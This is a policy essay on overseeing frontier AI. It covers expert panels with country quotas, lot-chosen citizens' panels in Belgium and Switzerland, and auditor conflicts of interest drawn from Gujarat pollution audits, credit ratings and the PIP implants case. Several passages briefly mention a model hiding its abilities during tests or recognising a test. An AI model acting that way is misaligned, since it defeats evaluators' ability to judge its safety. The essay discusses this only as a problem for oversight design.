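Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, criticized the country rule in October 2025, before the Commission had appointed anyone. The Commission needed member states to approve the regulation that set up the panel, and Zenner (2025) says in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that they used this to insist on national quotas. He doubted that states as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work. He wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that make them, including younger researchers and experts from abroad. He wrote that earlier European expert groups had relied on generalists who knew the policy debate better than the technology.

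Zenner also urged the Commission to use an exception. The Commission has to fill a country's seat only if a candidate from that country meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

A reasonable argument for the quotas is that the panel also advises national authorities, which enforce parts of the AI Act and may trust its advice more if they know someone on it. The quotas are also less restrictive than they sound, because 29 of the 60 seats remain even if all 31 countries fill their guaranteed seat.

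The appointments suggest that Zenner's worst fear did not come true, since Europe got a good number of the specialists he had asked for. Besides Brundage and Bengio, the list includes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR.AI. The list doesn't show which stronger candidates lost a place to the quotas.

The rule also matters less because it counts citizenship, not workplace. According to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*, only one of the panel's three Italians lives and works in Italy. The other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Cambridge reports that five members of the panel work or used to work at one research center there, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Counting citizenship makes it easier to find a good expert for each country, but it also weakens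 the case for spreading the seats. An Italian in Cambridge may know little about how Italian hospitals use AI, and colleagues tend to share assumptions whatever their nationality, which reduces the benefit of a larger panel under the jury theorem.

### Should governments approve the text?

Governments play a much larger part in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. Scientists write its long reports, but governments approve the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Member states also set the IPCC's rules of procedure, including its policy on conflicts of interest. But governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel and left the rules out of its founding resolution (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, 2026).

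Line-by-line approval makes a finding hard to dismiss later, because every government present has accepted the wording. It also lets governments remove findings they dislike. In 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, although the material stayed in the longer report. An AI panel would face similar pressure, since a sentence about where companies train the most dangerous models would concern very few countries, and those countries would be among those approving it.

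In April 2025, before the UN had settled the panel's design, researchers linked to Oxford University proposed a compromise that would separate the scientists from the politicians (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, with help from four working groups. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and then the report.

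The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any single state could add a public footnote recording its dissent. Councils representing industry and civil society could also add footnotes if their members were unanimous.

The footnotes are the best part of the proposal, because they make political disagreement visible and keep it apart from the scientific text. The weak point is the final vote, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the 40 states, or 27. Any 14 states could therefore block the report, and though they could not edit it themselves, they could use that threat to bargain for changes. A rule that the experts' text is published automatically after a deadline, with all the footnotes attached, would solve the problem. Morse and colleagues' proposal already offers some protection, since the working groups would publish their drafts without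 waiting for the council.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | What governments can do to the text | What a finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes; General Assembly appoints | Nothing | Discussion at the Global Dialogue |
| EU panel | European Commission, within the country limits | Nothing | The AI Office may examine a model |
| IPCC | Its scientific leadership, mostly from names that governments put forward | Approve the summary line by line | Use in climate negotiations |
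| Oxford proposal | Secretary-General proposes; a council of 40 states approves | Add footnotes; change wording by a two-thirds vote | Discussion at the Global Dialogue |

The UN chose a single panel of 40 experts. This gives the scientists more freedom than either the IPCC or the Oxford proposal would, but governments can more easily ignore a report they have never approved. A similar arrangement already existed for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, while the experts had full discretion over the content.

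### What a country seat is worth

The strongest argument for country seats is that people working in California or London can easily miss some failures. The UN panel's preliminary report describes machine translation into Tigrinya that turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Between 7 and 9 million people speak Tigrinya in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A developer could test a medical assistant thoroughly in English, claim that it was safe and be badly wrong about patients who speak Tigrinya. A panel with members from more countries is more likely to ask which languages the tests covered.

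Country seats also help a panel's findings gain acceptance in more countries. Most governments can't check a frontier model themselves, so they have to trust someone else's judgment, and many would find it awkward to rely on a panel of Americans and Britons. This benefit depends on the panel being independent in other ways, since a member from Senegal won't reassure a government that thinks the panel's donors chose its topics.

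Allocating seats by country helps much less with technical questions. Whether a model can hide its abilities during a test doesn't depend on where it is tested, and few people anywhere can find out. Each seat that goes to a weaker evaluator because of their country makes the panel's answer a little less reliable. The loss of reliability is small on a panel of 60 that can work in subgroups, but it would be serious on a panel of five.

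Geographic diversity would help these panels most in deciding which harms count as severe and how much risk is acceptable, but neither panel uses it for this. The EU panel mainly answers technical questions, for which citizenship matters little. The UN panel's membership is better suited to decisions about severity and acceptable risk, but its non-prescriptive mandate keeps it from setting a limit.

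Even with a broader mandate, the UN panel's 40 members would be an odd choice to speak for their countries, because they are all accomplished professionals. A professor from Nigeria may have more in common with a professor from Canada than with a market trader in Lagos. Choosing ordinary residents by lot would represent the public better, but would lose most of the expertise.

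## Citizens chosen by lot: public panels on AI

A citizens' panel, also called a citizens' assembly or citizens' jury, is a group of a few dozen ordinary residents chosen by lottery, so a market trader and a professor can sit on the same panel. The members study a question for several days, hear from experts and write recommendations. They need no knowledge of the subject. Their job is to work out what people like them would think if they had time to look into it. Ordinary people hold every seat, whereas an FDA committee gives the public one or two seats among the physicians, and a panel with seats by country fills them with professionals.

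### The Danish consensus conference

Lay panels on technology began in Denmark. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to assess new technology and encourage debate about it, held a "consensus conference" on genetic engineering in industry and farming. The name came from meetings in the United States at which medical experts agreed on the best treatment for a disease. The Danish conference used a panel of about 15 members of the public instead of a panel of experts.

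In the Danish format, the panel spends two weekends learning about the subject and writing questions. It helps choose the experts, questions them at a public hearing, and then writes its conclusions without them. It presents the document to an audience that includes politicians and journalists. In the early years the board advertised for volunteers in newspapers and picked a varied group, and later it sent invitations at random.

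The first conference seems to have influenced parliament, which kept genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research program. The board's close link with parliament probably helped. The board lost that link in 2012, when it became a private foundation.

### How the draw works

A modern panel usually chooses its members in four steps:

1. The organizers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses.
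2. People who want to take part reply and give their age, sex, region and education.
3. The organizers set a quota for each group, usually from population statistics.
4. A computer draws members from the volunteers so that the panel meets all the quotas as closely as possible.

The last step is hard because each person counts toward several quotas at once. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes algorithms that assign a probability to each panel that meets the quotas, and then draw one of those panels. Ideally, the probabilities give every volunteer a similar chance of being selected, but people from groups that rarely volunteer will always have a higher chance.

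Even a perfectly random panel of 60 is a poor opinion poll. The margin of error, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where *p* is the share of the population that holds an opinion and *n* is the number of members. For an even split and 60 members, that is about 13 percentage points either way. If half the country opposed releasing a model, a random panel could easily contain anywhere from 37 to 63 percent opponents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 US adults about AI in 2026 with a margin of 3.5 points.

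Quotas reduce the margin of error only for opinions that correlate with the traits they cover. If age, sex, region and education together explained a fifth of the variation in people's opinions, quotas on all four would cut the margin from 13 points to about 11.

The people who volunteer are a bigger problem. The organizers of two panels on AI published figures for each stage. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) covers a 2024 panel in Belgium, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers a 2025 panel in French-speaking Switzerland.

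| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 1,170 (7.2%) | 177 (2.5%) |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Margin of error for a purely random panel of that size | 13 points | 15 points |

The Swiss organizers also sent a questionnaire, which 734 people answered, so they could compare the volunteers with everyone who replied. Of the volunteers, 49 percent had a university-level education, against 44 percent of all respondents, and 7 percent placed themselves on the political right, against 11 percent. The draw brought the share with a university-level education down to 37.5 percent but raised the share on the right only to 8 percent.

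This comparison leaves out the nine-tenths of people who never answered. The organizers suspected the subject had put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Quotas on education can't correct for that, because a panel may fill its quota of members without a degree with people who enjoy talking about AI.

To reach reluctant people, Belgium sent half its invitations to people in less favorable economic circumstances, paid each member 320 euros and arranged child care. Its panel still had only two members with no more than a primary education, when the quotas called for about four.

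### The Belgian panel

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, organized the country's panel during the Belgian presidency of the Council of the EU and chose AI as the theme. The 60 members met in Brussels for six days over three weekends between February and April 2024, and only three dropped out.

On the first day, members tried 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defense, and wrote down questions that experts answered the next morning. On the second weekend, they discussed topics such as jobs, climate and security in small groups, and questioned the state secretary for digitalization. On the third weekend, members revised their draft after a group of experts criticized it, then voted on each part.

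The Belgian panel agreed on nine key messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them and that the EU should seek global agreements on the technology. Almost every vote was close to unanimous. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) finds that panels of this kind typically reach high agreement, and the broad wording of the Belgian messages must have made this easier. The organizers had asked for a vision, not specific recommendations, and had chosen not to cover how AI works because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological".

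Officials made little traceable use of the result. The panel was supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met. In its press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, the presidency acknowledged some distance between the citizens' concerns and the content of the Act. Political researchers Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart attended all three weekends and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that the organizers had probably never designed the output to serve a concrete policy goal.

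### The Swiss assembly

The Swiss panel was the best-documented panel on AI in 2025 or 2026. Its 40 members met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and went further than the Belgians by writing specific proposals.

A professor from the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. The panel also heard from two members of the Swiss parliament and a speaker from CH++, a technology policy organization. The panel members listed eight groups of issues, narrowed them to five, and drafted proposals for each, which they edited together on a large screen.

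The center published 20 proposals in February 2026. They include a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards and good practice. The members also wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions without people. The center describes the proposals as a "working basis" for discussion, and no public authority had promised to answer them.

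One proposal asks for long-term public funding for AI research and names EPFL as an example recipient. EPFL's AI center organized the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied its main expert, which is an obvious conflict of interest. But the members may have arrived wanting to fund universities. In the survey before the assembly, 57 percent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. Afterward the members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, though they had no way to judge speakers who weren't invited.

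### Can lay people judge technical claims?

Neither panel tried to judge a developer's safety claim. The best evidence on whether ordinary people could do so comes from research on juries.

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to a jury. The judges agreed with the jury about 78 percent of the time, and disagreement was no more common when the evidence was hard to follow. That is reassuring for public panels on AI, but few of those cases involved much science.

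In an experiment published in 2011, Valerie Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a videotaped mock trial with expert testimony on mitochondrial DNA, which many relatives share. Most understood the evidence well, although some made mistakes, and people who had taken more mathematics and science courses did better.

Spotting a flaw in a study is harder than following an explanation. In 2009 Bradley McAuliff and colleagues gave 248 people eligible for jury service a written case in which an expert relied on a study. The study was either sound or had one of three flaws: it had no control group, mixed up two possible causes, or used an experimenter who knew which result to expect. Readers marked down the study with no control group but missed the other two flaws. An earlier test of 144 Florida judges found that they were also poor at spotting flaws.

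Jurors also rely on an expert's credentials when they can't follow the argument. In a 1996 experiment by Joel Cooper and colleagues, mock jurors watched a trial about whether an industrial chemical had caused a worker's cancer. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was complicated, but not when it was simple.

These results suggest that a lay panel could follow a good explanation of a safety case and catch a glaring omission. It would probably miss the kind of problem that matters most in AI testing, such as a model that recognizes a test or has seen the answers in training, and it might well side with the most famous researcher present.

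Members of the Belgian and Swiss panels became more favorable to AI. Between the start and end of the Belgian panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Neither panel had a control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the discussions, the speakers or outside events.

A deliberative poll can better separate the effect of discussion from that of outside events. Researchers survey participants before and after several days of discussion and ask a control group the same questions. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together in Dallas and compared them with 844 others. Among Republicans who took part, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying for legal status fell from 79 to 40 percent. Opinions in the control group changed much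 less.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used the same design for AI in October 2025. It asked 202 people from across the United States, and 52 from Colorado, about Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as hiring and housing, with control groups of 273 and 67. This is a stronger test of opinion change than either European panel provided. It still can't show that the new opinions are better, since a one-sided briefing would also move participants' opinions away from the control group's.

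### Who decides what is safe enough

Rudner argued that whether evidence is good enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Knowing how a neural network works does not tell anyone how many lives a faster cure for cancer is worth. The main argument for lay panels is that the people who would bear the risk have a better claim to make such judgments than AI researchers do.

Developers now often make this judgment themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview in the fall of 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. Altman may be right about the tradeoff, since almost every useful technology does some harm. But his company earns money when people accept more risk,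 so he is poorly placed to settle it.

Researchers have also tended to ask experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) drew on the views of 166 experts and a public consultation. Anyone can reply to a consultation, so it has the same volunteer problem as a citizens' panel, but no draw to correct it.

An opinion poll would be cheaper than a panel, but polls rarely make people weigh trade-offs. Austin cites one in which 86 percent of Americans backed independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. That result doesn't show how much delay they would accept for how much safety. Panel members have time to weigh a six-month delay against a specific reduction in risk.

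Lay people can handle questions about AI when the questions are concrete. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* describes a jury of Brussels residents that considered a hypothetical AI system for sharing out electricity during a shortage. Engineers can say how much power is available, but they have no special authority on whose heating should go off first.

### Whoever picks the witnesses

The most serious objection to lay panels is that the organizers can steer them. Petit and Oleart call the Belgian panel "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic.

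Their evidence about the witnesses is strong. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. The reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. The organizers also worried that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the mix of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. That change makes the rise in members' trust in AI look less impressive. The presidency's acknowledgments also list a Microsoft employee as a member of the committee that oversaw the process.

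Petit and Oleart's claim about the panel's output is weaker. They say its economic ideas mostly favored private investment and low taxes. But the members also called for a fresh look at the economic system, suggested a robot tax, and warned that a few AI companies could become a danger to democracy. The organizers may have skewed the discussion without controlling its conclusions.

Whoever writes a panel's questions also influences its conclusions. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft and other companies backed a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute, academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and some of them then appeared as expert witnesses. Checking the materials was a useful safeguard. But according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions were how people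 should use agents and where users see the most value in them. A panel that starts with those questions is unlikely to conclude that companies should hold agents back.

A lottery protects panel members from capture. A developer can't lobby people whose names nobody knows until the draw, and members serve for only a few weekends, so they have no career on the panel to protect. The organizers are easier to capture. Firms that run panels for governments depend on those governments for their next contract, and Missions Publiques, which helped run the Belgian panel, had earlier lobbied the European Commission to hold one on technology.

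Part of the remedy is to let members help choose the witnesses, as the Danish format does. For a panel on AI risk, a developer and a critic could each pick a third of the witnesses, and the members could pick the rest. The developer and the critic would each put forward a side, as the case managers would in a science court. The critic should also be able to add its own pages to the briefing.

### Splitting the decision

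If lay people are good at deciding how much risk is acceptable but poor at finding flaws in tests, the obvious solution is to have them decide only how much risk is acceptable. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) recommends a similar division, in which assemblies judge values and acceptable risk and others diagnose technical incidents.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, such as a maximum increase in the likelihood that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is a limit on the abilities a model can have before it is too dangerous. Risk thresholds are more principled but harder to check, so Koessler and colleagues suggest using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly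 on capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model.

A lay panel could set the risk threshold. Suppose it accepts, for all frontier models combined, a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills more than 1,000 people. If 20 such models are in use, a technical body could give each an equal share of one in two million per year. It would then decide which abilities and safeguards keep a model below that figure, and examine each developer's evidence. Developers could challenge the technical body's findings but not the panel's limit.

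Britain has tried a similar panel in medicine. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the public health service on which treatments to pay for. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to debate questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should matter, while separate committees judged the evidence on each drug. NICE made the final decisions, and it declined to adopt a rule giving extra weight to people in immediate danger of death, though most of the council favored one.

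People are much less consistent about numbers than about values. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman showed this with about 3,000 people in some 500 mock juries, who decided how much a company should pay as punishment for harming someone. In 27 percent of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favored before the discussion. A panel that discussed a probability until it agreed on one could reach an equally extreme figure. It would be safer to ask members to compare AI with familiar risks, such as a dam above a town or a nuclear plant, and to take the median of their private votes. A second panel with different members and witnesses could check whether the answer depended on who took part.

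Somebody also has to turn the panel's answer into a rule. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, argues that following a panel means deferring blindly to a few people whom everyone else did not choose and cannot remove. In 2018 Ireland avoided this problem by putting an assembly's recommendation to end its constitutional ban on abortion to a referendum. Oregon has repeatedly had small panels study a ballot measure and write a statement for voters, who then decide. A referendum on a yearly probability would be hard to run, so a legislature could instead adopt the panel's limit or publish its reasons for choosing another.

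The split works best where the technical body can estimate the risk reasonably well, as it might for some kinds of cyberattack. It works badly for claims about a model's hidden aims, because experts disagree about these too much for a limit of one in two million to be useful. A panel could still help in those cases by deciding who should bear the burden of proof.

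## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: evidence from outside AI

If a lay panel set a limit on risk, somebody would still have to check that each developer stayed under it. In many industries, companies choose and pay the private firms that check them. Company accounts, bond ratings and many European safety certificates work this way. The arrangement saves public money and brings in specialists whom a government might struggle to hire, but it gives the firms a reason to please the companies they check.

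### A strict auditor and a lenient one

Suppose the law requires a company to get a yearly safety audit, and its product does not meet the standard. Two auditors each offer to do the work for $500,000. Proper testing costs an auditor $400,000, which leaves a profit of $100,000.

The strict auditor would report the failure, and the company would switch auditors, so the strict one would earn nothing from it the next year. The lenient auditor would pass the product and keep the client. Each year there is a 2 percent chance that someone exposes the false report, which would cost the lenient auditor $3 million in fines and lost business. That is an expected loss of $60,000 a year, less than its $100,000 profit, so being lenient is still profitable.

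In general, a false report pays when

q × D < G,

where *q* is the chance of exposure, *D* is the damage to the auditor if that happens, and *G* is what the auditor gains from the false report. In this example, *D* would have to exceed $5 million before honesty paid better. The lenient auditor can also skip the tests, because it already knows what it will write. It would then keep the whole $500,000, and *D* would have to exceed $25 million.

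A company can put pressure on its auditor without offering a bribe or even discussing the result, as long as it is free to hire another one. Reputation should limit this, since a certificate from a notoriously lenient auditor is worth little, but outsiders often can't tell which auditors are lenient until something goes badly wrong. Keeping a client can also be worth much more to an auditor than the audit fee. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it audited Enron's accounts, and it overlooked signs of the fraud that brought the company down.

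If a regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, passing a bad product no longer wins the auditor any business, so even a small chance of exposure is a reason to be honest. But skipping the tests still saves $400,000 and carries an expected loss of only $60,000, so the regulator would also have to check the auditors' work.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy of this kind in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. An auditor could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for false reports.

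Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Presumably, some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed audit and left the other 240 under the old system. The reform had four parts:

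1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

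At the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants still audited under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges' measurements put the figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look implausible.

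| | Old system | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports by about 80 percent but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This is probably the most useful result for designing an audit system, because it means the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

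The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

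The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because honest audits reduced pollution at the worst-polluting plants, where the regulator was ready to act on them. The regulator usually threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely when a plant was only slightly over.

### What the experiment can separate

Because plants were chosen for the reform at random, the experiment gives strong evidence that the whole package worked. But every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, the central pool, the re-checks and a fee almost twice the normal one all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

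The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been drifting down, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. The other plants showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but its timing was not randomized, so another change at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

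Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another, and the worked example supports this. If auditors were paid from a central pool but not randomly assigned, plants could still shop for a friendly auditor. Auditors who were paid more but never re-checked could take the money without auditing more accurately. A reformer who copies only the central pool therefore can't count on the same result.

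The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random and charging plants a fixed cost. J-PAL gives no measurements of how accurate the audit reports have been since then.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these grades. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, the agencies began charging the issuers (the companies and banks that sell the bonds) in the 1970s, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying. Under this "issuer pays" model, an issuer that expected a poor grade could take its business to another agency.

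Before 2008, credit rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many securities built from subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Those securities lost much of their value when borrowers stopped paying, and the losses helped cause the financial crisis. *Ratings Reform* (2011), by the law professor John Coffee, blames the agencies' lack of incentive to "get it right". It points to issuers paying for their own ratings, the small number of large agencies, and the agencies' near immunity from lawsuits.

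Agencies can also get ratings wrong by honest mistake, so the crisis alone doesn't show that payment was the problem. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give stronger evidence. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies, and found a wider gap where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of securities built from pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades, so some people at the agency could apparently see the problem.

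The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response. *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* describes its aims as reducing reliance on ratings, increasing disclosure, exposing agencies to more lawsuits and tightening public oversight. Issuers continued to pay for their ratings. In terms of the worked example, Congress tried to raise *q* and *D* but did not try to change *G*.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang) found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the Act. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades carried less information. The study does not cover mortgage securities, where the worst failures happened, so it may miss improvements there. But it shows a danger in relying on penalties. An auditor that fears lawsuits may protect itself by being pessimistic about everyone, and an AI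 auditor that failed every model would tell the public very little.

The Senate had also voted for a bolder change, the Franken-Wicker amendment, which would have created a board to choose which agency gave a new security its first rating (Dyess, *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*). That would have removed most of the issuer's power to shop around, as random assignment did in Gujarat. In the final law, Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

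### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a "notified body", a private firm that a government has authorized to check products against EU rules. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. TÜV also approved the implants' design in 2004.

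From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the authorities later advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP collapsed within weeks of the inspection, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) states that TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants, because EU rules for this type of device required it to certify the quality management system. Its auditors studied documents and visited the factory, including the purchasing department. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they learned an audit was coming.

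But PIP had not falsified its purchase records for the approved gel. It bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, roughly as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors could have noticed the mismatch by checking the purchasing department's records or by asking the approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV had a duty to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must act when there is evidence that a device may not comply. It left compensation to national law. German courts then rejected more than 240 claims, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also sided with the firm, according to TÜV Rheinland.

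French courts took longer to settle whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it two years later, so hundreds of women had to repay their compensation (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021 the appeal court that had cleared TÜV found it liable in a different case (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). More than 13,000 women were awarded €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Three months later an appeal court in Paris rejected many other women's claims (TÜV Rheinland, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, 2021).

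In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties, because the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. It sent the question of damages back to a lower court because the appeal judges had made TÜV pay for implants from 2001, before the fraud began. In January 2026 the Toulon court awarded 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to their lawyer, quoted in Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

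TÜV had argued that nobody would compare gel purchases with production unless they already suspected fraud, since a factory buys many materials and may hold old stock. That is a fair point about a month with few purchases, but it is much less convincing for a whole year with none.

The case is weaker evidence about payment than the other two. The 2023 ruling against TÜV found that the firm was careless, but did not find that it ignored the gel to keep a client. The case shows more directly that people can misunderstand what a certificate covers. TÜV certified that PIP had a good system on paper, while surgeons and patients reasonably took the approval to mean that the implants were safe. An AI certificate could easily mislead people in the same way. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes a growing market in which TÜV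 Rheinland, the British Standards Institution and other established certifiers sell AI assessments. Some assess how a company manages its risks and others how well a finished application performs, but neither kind shows that the underlying model is safe.

Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the scandal heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to a manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. A manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, but it may not apply to two at once for the same approval, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one.

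These rules would probably have caught PIP, since the fraud depended on advance notice. But nobody seems to have tested them as Duflo and colleagues tested the Gujarat reforms, and frauds on this scale are so rare that a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the rules work.

### A common fund for AI assessments

Outside assessors of AI models are mostly small organizations, and losing one large client could ruin them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the largest companies, that came to between $10 million and $50 million, enough for several AAL-2 audits a year at an estimated $1 million or more each.

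An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading developers, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

The plan's best feature is that the developer no longer picks its own assessor. That removes the main problem in the worked example, and the Franken-Wicker amendment would have done the same for bond ratings. Koivula and Tlaie also want protection against assessors who own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, which changing who pays the fee would not provide.

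Even if developers pooled their payments, they would share an interest in cheap, easy tests and could press the fund to choose assessors who offer them. The fund would also be voluntary, like the pool that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their panel, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. The obvious answer is a compulsory levy, like the fees that fund FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers. The new state laws on AI auditors could provide another legal basis.

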